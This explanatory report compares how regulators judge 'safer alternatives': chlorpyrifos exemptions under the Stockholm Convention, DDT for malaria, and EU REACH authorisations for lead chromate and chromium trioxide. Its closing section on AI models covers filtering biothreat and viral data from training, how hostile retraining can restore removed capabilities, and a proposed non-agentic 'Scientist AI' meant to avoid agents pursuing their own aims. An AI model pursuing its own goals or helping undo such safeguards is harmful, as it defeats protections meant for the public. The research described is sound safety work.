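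Safety was the main problem with the chemical alternatives. In a preliminary screening of some of them, the European Chemicals Agency raised concerns about members of all five main insecticide families on the list. An earlier review had already listed some pyrethroids, a large family of synthetic insecticides, as possible persistent organic pollutants. Neonicotinoids such as imidacloprid endanger bees and other pollinators. The working group did not rule these chemicals out, but it wanted them carefully assessed before anyone adopted them.

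The claim that every use had an alternative was thus better supported than the claim that every use had a safer one. Many of the products a farmer could buy next season might prove to be regrettable substitutions. The methods with the best safety case, such as integrated pest management, require training and may temporarily reduce harvests. The working group still recommended a ban without exemptions, and suggested that the treaty's technical assistance programme account for possible production losses.

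### Seven exemptions from the committee

POPRC met in Rome in September 2024 to consider the draft. Members from Switzerland, Finland, Jordan, Canada, Japan and several other countries supported a ban without exemptions. China's member objected that the draft did not address the exemptions governments had requested or the cost of alternatives in developing countries. An observer from China said the alternatives cost three or four times as much and were less effective. Kenya's member wanted time to test methods that nobody had studied in tropical conditions.

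The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, reminded members that an exemption needed a scientific basis, and cited papers from China as an example of suitable evidence. Kenya's member asked how countries without the capacity to produce such papers could be expected to provide them. The question was fair, because a small country may need a chemical as much as a large one does but lack the research institutes to document that need.

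By the end of the week the committee had settled on seven exempted uses:

- planthoppers, stem borers and leaf rollers in rice;
- scale insects in citrus;
- grubs on peanuts;
- beetles on sugar cane;
- locusts;
- ticks on cattle;
- borers and termites in the foundations of buildings.

The list included all three crops that China had asked for. It also included Kenya's use on cattle, even though IPEN told the meeting that Kenya was about to ban it. Kenya's member replied that there was no ban, only a discussion about how to manage highly hazardous pesticides.

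Two other requests failed. Cameroon's member wanted an exemption to control weevils in cotton, an important crop there. Sierra Leone's member wanted one for maize and said other African countries might ask for it too, but he was still waiting for details from his ministry. The group that negotiated the text had discussed both uses and agreed that alternatives were available and affordable.

As a compromise, the committee added a note that some countries might need more time to stop using chlorpyrifos for certain combinations of crop and pest. Cameroon's member argued that the reasons for the listed exemptions would apply to other crops. His argument was reasonable, because the working group had identified alternatives for rice and citrus too. The committee never stated how cheap or effective an alternative had to be to rule out an exemption for a crop.

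### Twenty-two exemptions from the parties

The Conference of the Parties took up the recommendation in Geneva in spring 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), delegates first agreed to consider exemptions only for named pairs of crop and pest, not for agriculture in general. Many governments then proposed pairs, citing food security and the lack of alternatives that had proved effective under their national conditions. Others replied that POPRC had already reviewed the exemptions, and that late additions avoided scientific scrutiny.

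The final list of exemptions, in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), covers 18 crops and four other uses: controlling locusts, leaf-cutting ants and cattle ticks, and protecting wood in foundations. The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) criticizes the parties for tripling the number of exempted uses without review by the committee's experts.

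POPRC had recommended exemptions for six combinations of crop and pest, on four crops. The parties approved 58, if each entry in the final list counts once, and the crops now include wheat, maize, soya beans and cotton. Soya beans have ten entries. Cotton has seven and maize has eight, though the committee's negotiators had rejected both crops. The entries for those two crops do not include the weevils that worried Cameroon's member. Pineapples are also on the list. The Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farms, had allowed chlorpyrifos on pineapples as an exception in 2021 but said it would not renew it.

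India's pesticide manufacturers led the opposition to the listing with their government's support, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, a trade-press report. Jayakumar Chelaton, chair of the campaign group PAN International, accused a few countries of adding exemptions to protect companies' profits (Bukedde's *Stockholm Convention parties to phase out toxic pesticide chlorpyrifos*). Commercial interest clearly played a part in India's case, but it is a less convincing explanation for a country that imports all its chlorpyrifos and whose farmers would pay several times as much for the substitutes.

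IPEN argues that alternatives exist for every use and that no exemption was justified. It cites the many and varied countries that have already stopped using chlorpyrifos, and agroecology, which means managing a farm so that pests do not build up. The exempting countries doubt that results from elsewhere will hold on their own farms. American officials made the same argument about strawberries. This argument is sometimes correct, but it is a reason to run local trials, which the decision on chlorpyrifos does not require.

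A government only has to notify the treaty's secretariat that it intends to produce or use chlorpyrifos for a purpose on the list. It does not have to show that the alternatives fail in its own fields. Growers who used methyl bromide, by contrast, needed their governments to make a new case for every exemption, and the exempted amounts fell steadily. The main constraint on chlorpyrifos is the five-year time limit, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025) reports. That limit may not be final, since at the same conference the parties gave South Korea four more years to use two other listed chemicals in fire-fighting foam.

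The UN formally notified governments of the listing on 16 December 2025. Under the treaty, the amendment takes effect one year later, on 16 December 2026, except in countries that opt out or accept amendments only by ratifying them. COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention* gives an earlier date, 9 October 2026, but the one-year period runs from the UN notice.

### DDT and the mosquitoes

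In Rome, China's member had urged the committee to strike a balance like the treaty's on DDT. DDT was one of the first 12 chemicals the treaty controlled, but governments restricted it under Annex B instead of eliminating it. Countries may make and use it only to control insects that carry disease, chiefly the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses to kill mosquitoes that settle there.

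The treaty treats chlorpyrifos in almost the opposite way to DDT, which malaria programmes may use but farmers may not. Farmers may still use chlorpyrifos, but malaria programmes may not. India and China had asked to keep it for public health, but neither POPRC nor the parties exempted that use. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends chlorpyrifos for killing mosquito larvae, but it regards killing larvae only as a supplement to bed nets and indoor spraying, and it does not list chlorpyrifos as an insecticide for either.

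A country may use DDT when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives" are not available. Its government makes the initial judgement. The government must enter the country in a register, follow the WHO's recommendations and report how much DDT it uses and under what conditions. It does not need approval for a specific tonnage.

The word "locally" matters because of insecticide resistance. When a programme sprays the same chemical for years, the surviving mosquitoes breed, and the chemical eventually stops working in that area. Pyrethroids are the usual choice against mosquitoes, but the POPs Review Committee's draft on chlorpyrifos notes more evidence of growing resistance to them than to other classes of insecticide. Even a cheap, legal and widely sold pyrethroid is no alternative in a district where the mosquitoes survive it, and whether a district has an alternative can change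 within a few years.

South Africa has justified its use of DDT on these grounds. A statement published by People's Assembly, a site that follows the country's parliament, refers to high resistance to pyrethroids in *Anopheles funestus*, a major carrier of malaria there. The country uses DDT as part of a "mosaic" that also includes pyrethroids. The aim is to slow resistance by not exposing all the mosquitoes to the same chemical.

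This argument is harder to answer than a claim that nothing else works, because DDT's role here is to help keep its substitutes effective. Another good insecticide would not remove that reason for keeping it. India and its pesticide manufacturers argued similarly that chlorpyrifos prevents pests from becoming resistant to pyrethroids. Taken far enough, the argument would justify keeping almost any insecticide. It is more persuasive for malaria, where fewer chemicals are suitable and people die when they fail.

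A group of experts reviews the evidence on DDT every two years, and the Conference of the Parties then evaluates, in consultation with the WHO, whether the world still needs it. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental treaties, the experts have advised countries to spray DDT indoors only where it is most appropriate, based on how malaria spreads, which insecticides the mosquitoes resist and what is practical.

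At the 2025 conference many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT because they lacked alternatives, and that they could not phase it out that year. On the same day the parties concluded that using DDT against malaria was justified "only in a few specific settings". The two positions are compatible as long as each country decides for itself whether it is one of those settings.

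Exemptions for chlorpyrifos expire, but a country can register for one without proving that it lacks local alternatives. Countries are supposed to use DDT only where local alternatives are lacking, but their permission has no end date. Reviews since the treaty took effect in 2004 have narrowed the case for using DDT but have not eliminated it.

Some newer methods may narrow it further. The insecticide broflanilide proved highly effective and long-lasting against mosquitoes in Tanzania, Benin and Burkina Faso, including those that resist pyrethroids. But it falls within the OECD's definition of PFAS, so it may be persistent and harmful too. Since 2021 the WHO has also recommended two malaria vaccines, which protect children without the use of insecticide. The parties have asked the secretariat to study how to safely dispose of waste from DDT's alternatives, especially old insecticide-treated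 nets.

Countries had until 30 June 2026 to report their production and use of DDT in 2024 and 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires*. The expert group met in Geneva that September, and the parties will decide at their next conference whether DDT is still needed.

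## Lead chromate paint and chromium plating under REACH

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that wants to keep using a substance on the authorisation list often has to prove that the alternatives fail, which a government seeking a chlorpyrifos exemption does not have to do. For years, though, the European Commission granted permission even when it had doubts about the proof. Two court cases, one about yellow and red pigments and the other about chrome plating, have made it much harder for the Commission to do this.

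### Two routes to an authorisation

*Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that settled the pigment case, sets out the two routes to authorisation in Article 60 of REACH. Under Article 60(2), the Commission must grant an authorisation if the company adequately controls the risk, which generally means keeping exposure below the level at which the substance starts to do harm. The company still has to submit an analysis of alternatives, but the Commission can't refuse just because an alternative exists.

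For some substances, including many that cause cancer, scientists cannot identify a safe level. A company that uses one of these must take the second route, Article 60(4), and meet two conditions. The social and economic benefits of the use must outweigh the risk, and there must be no suitable alternative substance or technology. If a suitable alternative exists, the use fails the test even if its benefits are very large.

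A company's analysis of alternatives covers the risks of each candidate, whether switching would be technically and economically feasible, and any research the company is doing or plans to do. The candidates can include a different technique or a redesigned product that no longer needs the chemical's function, according to *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives*, a 2019 paper by the environmental law charity ClientEarth and the campaign group ChemSec. If the substance serves its purpose only at a later stage, the company has to look for alternatives at that stage. For instance, a firm that mixes pigment into paint has to consider what the painted metal needs.

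The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then holds a public consultation, in which competitors can dispute the company's account. But ClientEarth and ChemSec report that firms selling alternatives do not routinely check the agency's website and often never hear about the consultation.

A company that applied on time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so a slow decision benefits applicants with weak cases.

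### Six uses of two pigments

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments used to colour bridges, cranes, warning signs, road markings and plastics. They can also cause cancer and harm reproduction. The EU added them to the authorisation list in 2012 and banned their sale and use from 21 May 2015, except by companies with permission.

DCC Maastricht, representing a Canadian manufacturer, applied in November 2013 to sell both pigments for six uses. ClientEarth's *EU Tribunal deems lead chromates authorisation illegal* (2019) identifies the supplier as that manufacturer, Dominion Colour Corporation. ECHA's committee for risk assessment could not find a safe level for either pigment, so DCC could seek authorisation only under Article 60(4). ECHA's committee for socio-economic analysis accepted that DCC's customers had no feasible alternative.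 It recommended long authorisations, partly because new pigments take so long to develop and partly because it considered the risks very low.

Other evidence contradicted the application. During the public consultation, rival paint makers and their customers described substitutes already on the market. Two member states and Norway told the other governments that nobody in their countries used lead chromates in yellow road paint, and one of those member states had banned this use 20 years earlier. EVISA (2019), a network for specialists in chemical analysis, quotes Sweden as arguing that several member states had almost entirely phased out the pigments and that "plenty of alternatives" were available.

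The European Commission authorised all six uses in September 2016, after 23 member states voted in favour, three voted against and two abstained. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016* acknowledged "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives". Because of these difficulties, the Commission capped DCC's annual sales at 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red, and shortened the time before each use would be reviewed.

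| Use of both pigments | Review period the committee recommended | Review period the Commission set | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pigment into paint | 12 years | 7 years | Refused in 2022 |
| Industrial painting of metal | 12 years | 7 years | Refused in 2022 |
| Professional painting of metal and roads | 7 years | 4 years | Lapsed in 2019 |
| Mixing pigment into premixes for plastics | 12 years | 7 years | Refused in 2022 |
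| Colouring plastics | 12 years | 7 years | Refused in 2022 |
| Hot-melt road marking | 7 years | 4 years | Lapsed in 2019 |

Under the most important condition, customers could use the pigments only where the performance they needed was "technically achievable only by using that substance". Customers had until June 2017 to explain why they needed the pigments, and DCC had until the end of that year to describe the permitted uses more precisely.

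### The Commission's objections and the Court's answers

Campaign groups asked the Commission to reconsider, and it refused. Sweden sued in November 2016. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the authorisation on 7 March 2019 in case T-837/16. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, which upheld the annulment on 25 February 2021 in case C-389/19 P. Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament supported Sweden, while ECHA supported the Commission.

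Both courts began with the burden of proof. Article 60(4) allows an authorisation only if there is no suitable alternative, so the applicant has to show that there is none. The Commission must check the evidence and refuse if it is insufficient. Neither the Commission nor a competitor has to prove that an alternative exists. The Commission accepted that the burden lay with the applicant but objected to how much proof the General Court seemed to require.

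The General Court had written that an applicant fails if uncertainties remain about the lack of alternatives. The Commission called this an impossible standard, because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the standard did not demand absolute certainty. The Commission may grant an authorisation when the remaining uncertainties are negligible, as long as it has examined the case in detail and has enough reliable information. It may not rely on assumptions that are unconfirmed or that the evidence contradicts. The Court did not define "negligible", which leaves room for later disputes. The lack of a definition hardly mattered in this case, because the Commission had stated its own doubts in the decision.

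The Commission also argued that it had granted only a partial authorisation, limited to cases where nothing else would work. The Court held that this limit was not a real restriction, because it repeated a condition that Article 60(4) already imposes on every authorisation. A painter or an inspector can't tell from such a condition which cranes qualify. The Commission had authorised the uses in 2016 and asked customers to justify them in 2017, but the Court ruled that it must establish the lack of alternatives before it grants authorisation.

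The last dispute was about performance. The Commission conceded that alternatives were on sale for these uses but said they did not perform as well as lead chromate. It claimed the discretion to decide how much loss of performance was acceptable, and said it had set the limit at zero. By that standard, it argued, no alternative was technically feasible, and it had never been uncertain about this. It also argued that judges should intervene only if it had made a manifest error.

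The Court did not believe that the Commission had reasoned this way, given the doubts in the Commission's decision. It added that a zero threshold, meaning a general rule that a replacement may never perform worse, would have been unlawful anyway. One purpose of REACH is to get dangerous substances replaced, and such a rule would add a condition that is not in the law and would probably prevent much of that replacement.

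The Commission was right that judging technical feasibility requires first deciding how much performance a user can give up. The Court did not say how much. It rejected zero loss only "as a matter of principle", so a company can presumably still show that a particular use tolerates none, for example because a safety standard prescribes the exact colour. The company would have to prove this for that use, rather than assume that any alternative must match the old chemical's performance.

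The Swedish Chemicals Agency thought the first judgment would help companies that had already invested in substitutes. "It should pay off to be in the lead", one of its officials commented in *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019). A zero threshold puts those companies at a disadvantage, since a competitor can keep using the old pigment as long as the new one is even slightly worse.

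### Why the annulled limits stayed in force

The General Court's annulment in 2019 would have given DCC more freedom to sell the pigments, though the court believed it would force the company to stop. DCC had applied on time, so without a valid decision it could have gone back to selling them while its application was pending, with no cap on tonnage. It could also have resumed the two uses for which permission ran out in May 2019 and which it had not asked to renew. The Commission admitted to the Court of Justice that it too had misunderstood this during the first case.

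The Court of Justice kept the effects of the annulled authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision, because the authorisation, though unlawful, at least limited sales.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022* (2022) refused the four remaining uses. The Commission disagreed with its own scientific committee, citing the substitutes that other paint makers had described in the consultation and the member states where firms had switched decades earlier. It already had most of this evidence in 2016, when it responded to its doubts by shortening the review periods. In 2022 it concluded that DCC had failed to prove its case. The Commission did not have to show that every crane or plastic container had a substitute, and it did not go on to weigh benefits against risks.

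The health gain from the refusal is hard to judge. The socio-economic committee had expected little benefit from a ban because it thought the risks were very low. But that judgement depended on workers using protective equipment as the application described, and the risk committee doubted that the equipment would always be as effective in practice. The refusal came two months before the authorisation for those uses was due to expire unless DCC sought a review. By then the company had been able to sell the pigments for almost seven years past the ban's original date.

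Refusals had been rare. The first came in February 2019, according to Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises companies. IPEN complained in 2021 that the Commission had rejected almost none of nearly 200 applications, even where the evidence had serious gaps. A low refusal rate doesn't prove leniency, since companies with hopeless cases may not apply. ClientEarth and ChemSec's open letter, *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, called the pigment case "the tip of the iceberg". The Commission defended a zero threshold all the way to the EU's highest court, which suggests that it did not regard the pigment decision as an isolated mistake.

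### The Commission's test applied to an invented firm

In May 2020, while its appeal was pending, the European Commission explained how it would apply the General Court's ruling. Its *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) distinguishes an alternative that is suitable "in general" from one that is also feasible for the applicant.

An alternative is suitable in general if it is safer than the listed substance, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and available, meaning that suppliers can produce enough of it and may legally sell it. It must be feasible outside the laboratory and under normal conditions. A product still in research and development does not count, however advanced the research. The Commission then asks whether the applicant and its customers could use the alternative.

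A hypothetical firm paints 10,000 steel waste containers a year with yellow lead chromate paint. Its rivals have switched to a lead-free pigment that needs two coats instead of one. The new pigment is safer, the rivals make a profit, and suppliers can meet the whole market's demand. A suitable alternative is therefore available in general.

This firm has only one spray booth, and a second coat would halve its output. It earns €60 on each container before fixed costs of €400,000 a year. Halving output would turn its annual profit of €200,000 into a loss of €100,000. A second booth would solve the problem, but it would cost €900,000 and take 18 months to install, so the alternative is not feasible for this applicant for now.

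The Commission can still authorise the firm to use lead chromate if the benefits outweigh the risk, but the firm must also submit a substitution plan, which commits it to switching by a set timetable. The firm might promise to order the booth within three months, have it running by month 21, win its customers' approval by month 24 and then stop using lead chromate. It would have to justify each step and explain what could go wrong, such as a late delivery, and how it would respond.

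Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| What is different (invented cases) | Is there a suitable alternative in general? | Is it feasible for this firm? | Consequence under Article 60(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm could apply the second coat with a little overtime | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| The firm needs a second spray booth first | Yes | Not yet | Authorisation possible with a substitution plan |
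| The new pigment works only in laboratory trials | No | – | Authorisation possible without a plan |
| Suppliers can make only a small fraction of what users need | No | – | Authorisation possible without a plan |
| The new pigment is just as likely to cause cancer | No | – | Authorisation possible without a plan |

The overtime case reflects a rule the Commission added when it refused DCC's application in 2022. If an alternative performs somewhat worse, the Commission will normally treat it as infeasible only when the applicant shows that it and its customers could not cope with the loss through reasonable extra effort. This replaces the zero threshold with a judgement about effort. Officials and companies will disagree about what is reasonable, but they will at least argue about the user's circumstances instead of the old chemical's best qualities.

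The rules for methyl bromide counted an alternative only if it was "available to the user". Under REACH, an alternative that rivals can use obliges the applicant to plan a switch, even if the applicant can't use it yet. The drawback is that a firm has a reason to argue that an alternative is not ready anywhere, since the firm then needs no plan. That claim should be easier to refute than a claim about the firm's own spray booth, because a competitor can point to its sales.

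### Chrome plating and the breadth of a use

Chromium trioxide is the main ingredient of many chrome-plating baths. An electric current deposits chromium from the bath onto a metal part, which makes the part harder, more resistant to corrosion or shinier. Chromium trioxide causes cancer, but the finished coating is chromium metal, so the danger is mainly to workers and people who live near plating plants.

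In 2020 the Commission authorised several uses of chromium trioxide on an application that was in Chemservice's name but covered many other firms. In February 2021, in the same week as the final pigment judgment, a committee of the European Parliament pledged to challenge the authorisation in court (Hunter, 2021, *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*).

On 20 April 2023, in case C-144/21, the Court of Justice ruled largely in the Parliament's favour and annulled the authorisation for functional chrome plating, other surface treatments in aerospace, and surface treatments in "various industry sectors", including building products and cars. *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish summary from the University of Copenhagen, explains that the Commission had weighed the benefits using an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives.

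The information was deficient partly because the uses were so broad. Suppose a plating firm coats ten kinds of part, and a safer coating works on seven of them. If the firm describes its use as "chrome plating of metal parts", it can say that no alternative exists, because nothing replaces chromium for all ten. If it describes each kind of part as a separate use, it can say that for only three.

A broad description can also hurt the applicant. In its account of the 2019 pigment judgment, ClientEarth points out that when a company does not define its uses narrowly, doubts about one can undermine its case for all the others. If regulators insist on proof for every part, the plating firm could lose permission even for the three kinds that need chromium, because it cannot show that alternatives are lacking for the other seven. A broad description helps the firm when regulators instead look for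 one replacement that works for every part.

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains what officials now expect from companies. Companies can group products that need the same functions at the same level of performance instead of assessing each product separately, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too vague. Companies must also justify the level of performance they say they need for each function.

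Customers' tastes had become a common justification for using these substances. ClientEarth's *Lead chromate case & SEAC* (2021) accuses ECHA's socio-economic committee (SEAC) of accepting such claims with little evidence. When Hapoc applied to use chromium trioxide, SEAC ultimately based its conclusion on what final customers found attractive. One member dissented, arguing that Hapoc had not convincingly shown that the detailed look of some plated parts could drive demand for a whole car. In another case, SEAC asked whether consumer surveys supported the claimed performance requirements, and the company's customer could not provide any.

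ClientEarth wants companies to base their requirements on criteria that others can verify, such as legal standards, certification rules or independently audited tests. It would accept customers' preferences only if the company documents them, most customers share them, and those customers know about the hazard. The last condition is demanding, but it addresses a real problem, because a buyer who prefers a shinier finish may not know that it involves a carcinogen.

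The Commission has moved some way towards this position. It now wants robust evidence that customers would reject an alternative even after the company has explained why it needs to switch. It also reviewed its pending applications in light of the 2023 judgment and found 12 that did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not properly justified the functions and performance they required. It asked these applicants for the missing information instead of refusing their applications.

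Campaigners could fairly object to these second chances, since a company that applied on time can keep using the substance while it improves its file. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss applications with too little information, but the Commission did not accept the recommendation. In its defence, many more companies had applied than it could handle, and a sudden refusal could close plants that have a good case but a poorly written application.

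The delay has also removed some protection. In the chromium case the Court kept the effects of the annulled authorisation in force for only one year. The Commission failed to make a new decision in that time, and by May 2025 it still had not replaced the authorisation. Since 20 April 2024, firms covered by the application have been able to keep using chromium trioxide without meeting the old authorisation's conditions or monitoring requirements. The Court had avoided this outcome for the pigments by setting no time limit.

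A plating firm that now submits its own, more precise application is not entitled to keep using chromium trioxide while it waits for a decision, because the application deadline passed years ago. For now, the firm depends on the broad Chemservice application, which the Court found inadequate. If the Commission refused that application, the firm would have to stop using chromium trioxide until it got a decision on its own.

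### Moving chromium from authorisation to restriction

The EU now proposes to stop deciding these cases one application at a time. According to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction, like the one planned for PFAS, after receiving far more applications than expected. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026) reports that the socio-economic committee agreed a draft opinion covering 13 compounds of hexavalent chromium, the form found in chromium trioxide. The committee took comments from 17 June to 17 August 2026 and planned to finalise its opinion at a later meeting.

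The list includes barium chromate, which companies might otherwise have adopted as a regrettable substitute. ECHA has proposed several options of differing strictness. Sagentia, another consultancy, warns that firms that use large amounts may struggle to meet the environmental emission limits whichever option the EU chooses.

Each company seeking authorisation must show that it has no suitable alternative. Under a restriction, the authorities must instead justify the limits, and a company that meets them would not normally have to show that it lacks an alternative. The change should reduce emissions at plants that now operate without binding conditions and free officials from judging hundreds of applications. But a firm that controls its emissions well could keep using hexavalent chromium even if its competitors had found something safer. How far the restriction encourages substitution would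 depend on which uses it bans outright and how expensive the limits are to meet.

The Commission also announced a full revision of REACH in 2020, then postponed it several times. An internal watchdog, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Ranger (2026) reports in *EU REACH regulation* that the Commission considered it unhelpful to reopen the law when industry needs certainty and predictability.

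Chemical industry groups had warned that European companies were losing ground to foreign competitors, and they welcomed the decision. Campaigners blame lobbying for it. Food Packaging Forum cites a count by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that Commission members had met industry 93 times and civil society groups 14 times. The count shows unequal access, but it can't establish why the Commission changed its mind.

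Smaller changes may still come. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), from the flame-retardant industry's association, pinfa, reports that the Commission is looking for ways to simplify the rules through committees of member states, without involving the Parliament. The Commission has also continued to use restrictions. *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026), from the EU Chemicals Platform, counts 11 adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages of evaluation.

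Article 60 remains in force as the courts have interpreted it. In November 2026 ministers approved a law to simplify chemicals rules, but it deals with labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, as The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) explains. Companies are still applying for authorisation under Article 60. ECHA's committees agreed 11 draft opinions on applications at their March 2026 meetings, all concerning hexavalent chromium, according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026).

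## AI models built without the dangerous capability

A company might use an AI model to find and fix flaws in its software, and a biologist might use one to develop an enzyme that still works at 60°C. Neither needs everything the strongest models can do. If a model without some dangerous ability does the job acceptably well and is considerably safer, it could count as an alternative, as POPRC uses the term for chemicals. Developers already build models without particular abilities, and some have measured what users lose.

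Developers often make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This safety training comes after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, cites an argument that safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and change them. Some researchers therefore try to prevent models from learning the dangerous material at all.

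### Leaving text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. Each model processed 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

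The filter began with a keyword search that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. An AI model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of documents passed the search without being flagged. A second program, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

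For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the second check and dropped every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology text to letting dangerous text through. In a shorter final stage, they dropped all the flagged documents for one model, and for another they kept the nearly half that passed the second check.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so they threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on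 tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology.

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. But people can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer removed.

A model may still be able to use a fact it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so when a model can collect and combine many.

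By the standards of the chemical regimes, the study establishes little more than technical feasibility. The researchers stopped training once the models could answer half of the original test questions, so few people would choose these models over a leading one for ordinary work. A developer who is about to train a new model can add a filter at little expense, but one who has already trained a model would have to start again.

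Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' other abilities. In their largest models, the filter slowed learning about medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in computing power, which would also make the models useless to a hospital.

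The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering is more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, and warns that filters are costly and make errors. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other teams had trained without toxic text, some of which were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. Filtering fails to remove this harm even though it is almost entirely separate from the model's function, since hardly any user needs an abusive chatbot.

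### Protein models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a model trained on millions of these chains can predict whether a mutation is likely to damage the protein. This helps people design drugs and enzymes, but it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The developers of two well-known biology models left some viral data out of training to limit dangerous capabilities. Evo 2, which learns from DNA, was not trained on viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting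 the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. It is unknown how well Evo 2 would have performed if its training had included the missing viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included them, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. The score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

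A biologist who designs enzymes would therefore lose almost nothing by using the filtered model. A vaccine researcher would lose about two-thirds of the benefit of a larger model, and might reasonably say that the filtered model is not an alternative.

The safety gain is harder to judge. In the largest model, most of the drop in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models were best at predicting those. These may not be the viruses that pose the greatest danger. Several other virus families showed almost no drop, or had too little data to tell. There is no accepted method yet for converting such scores into a risk of harm.

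Developers also have to decide how much data to leave out. In the models with 650 million weights, excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 42 times as many entries as excluding only viruses that infect humans, but increased the models' errors on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The damage was also largely confined to the excluded virus families. A developer could therefore leave out a small group of viruses and still offer a useful model to someone who studies plant diseases.

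Further training can restore the performance lost to data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the removed data.

### A system that answers questions but has no goals

Filtering changes what a model knows, but another approach is to change what kind of system it is. Many AI systems now work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of actions to reach a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to achieve anything in it.

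Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. Their proposed system would have intelligence but no goals and very limited means to act.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a system that would have two parts. The first would form theories that might explain what people have observed. The second would answer questions by weighting those theories by probability, and would state how uncertain each answer is. A chemist could ask whether a compound is likely to bind to a certain protein and get a probability, but the system would not order the compound or run the experiment. It could also check the actions of an ordinary AI agent.

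The Scientist AI design addresses the danger that an AI system will pursue its own aims. It does much less about a person who asks a dangerous question and acts on the answer. A Scientist AI with detailed knowledge of pathogens might be safer than an agent in the first respect but no safer in the second, just as HFCs protected the ozone layer but still warmed the climate.

How much users would lose depends on the job. A researcher who wants an explanation may lose very little. A security team that wants its software repaired overnight would have to run the tests and edit the code itself.

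Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that goal-seeking behaviour could still arise in subtle ways. Their long-term plan also involves training both parts from scratch. At that stage of development, their 2025 proposal would not have counted as an alternative under REACH, but POPRC might have called it technically feasible if people expected a working version soon.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

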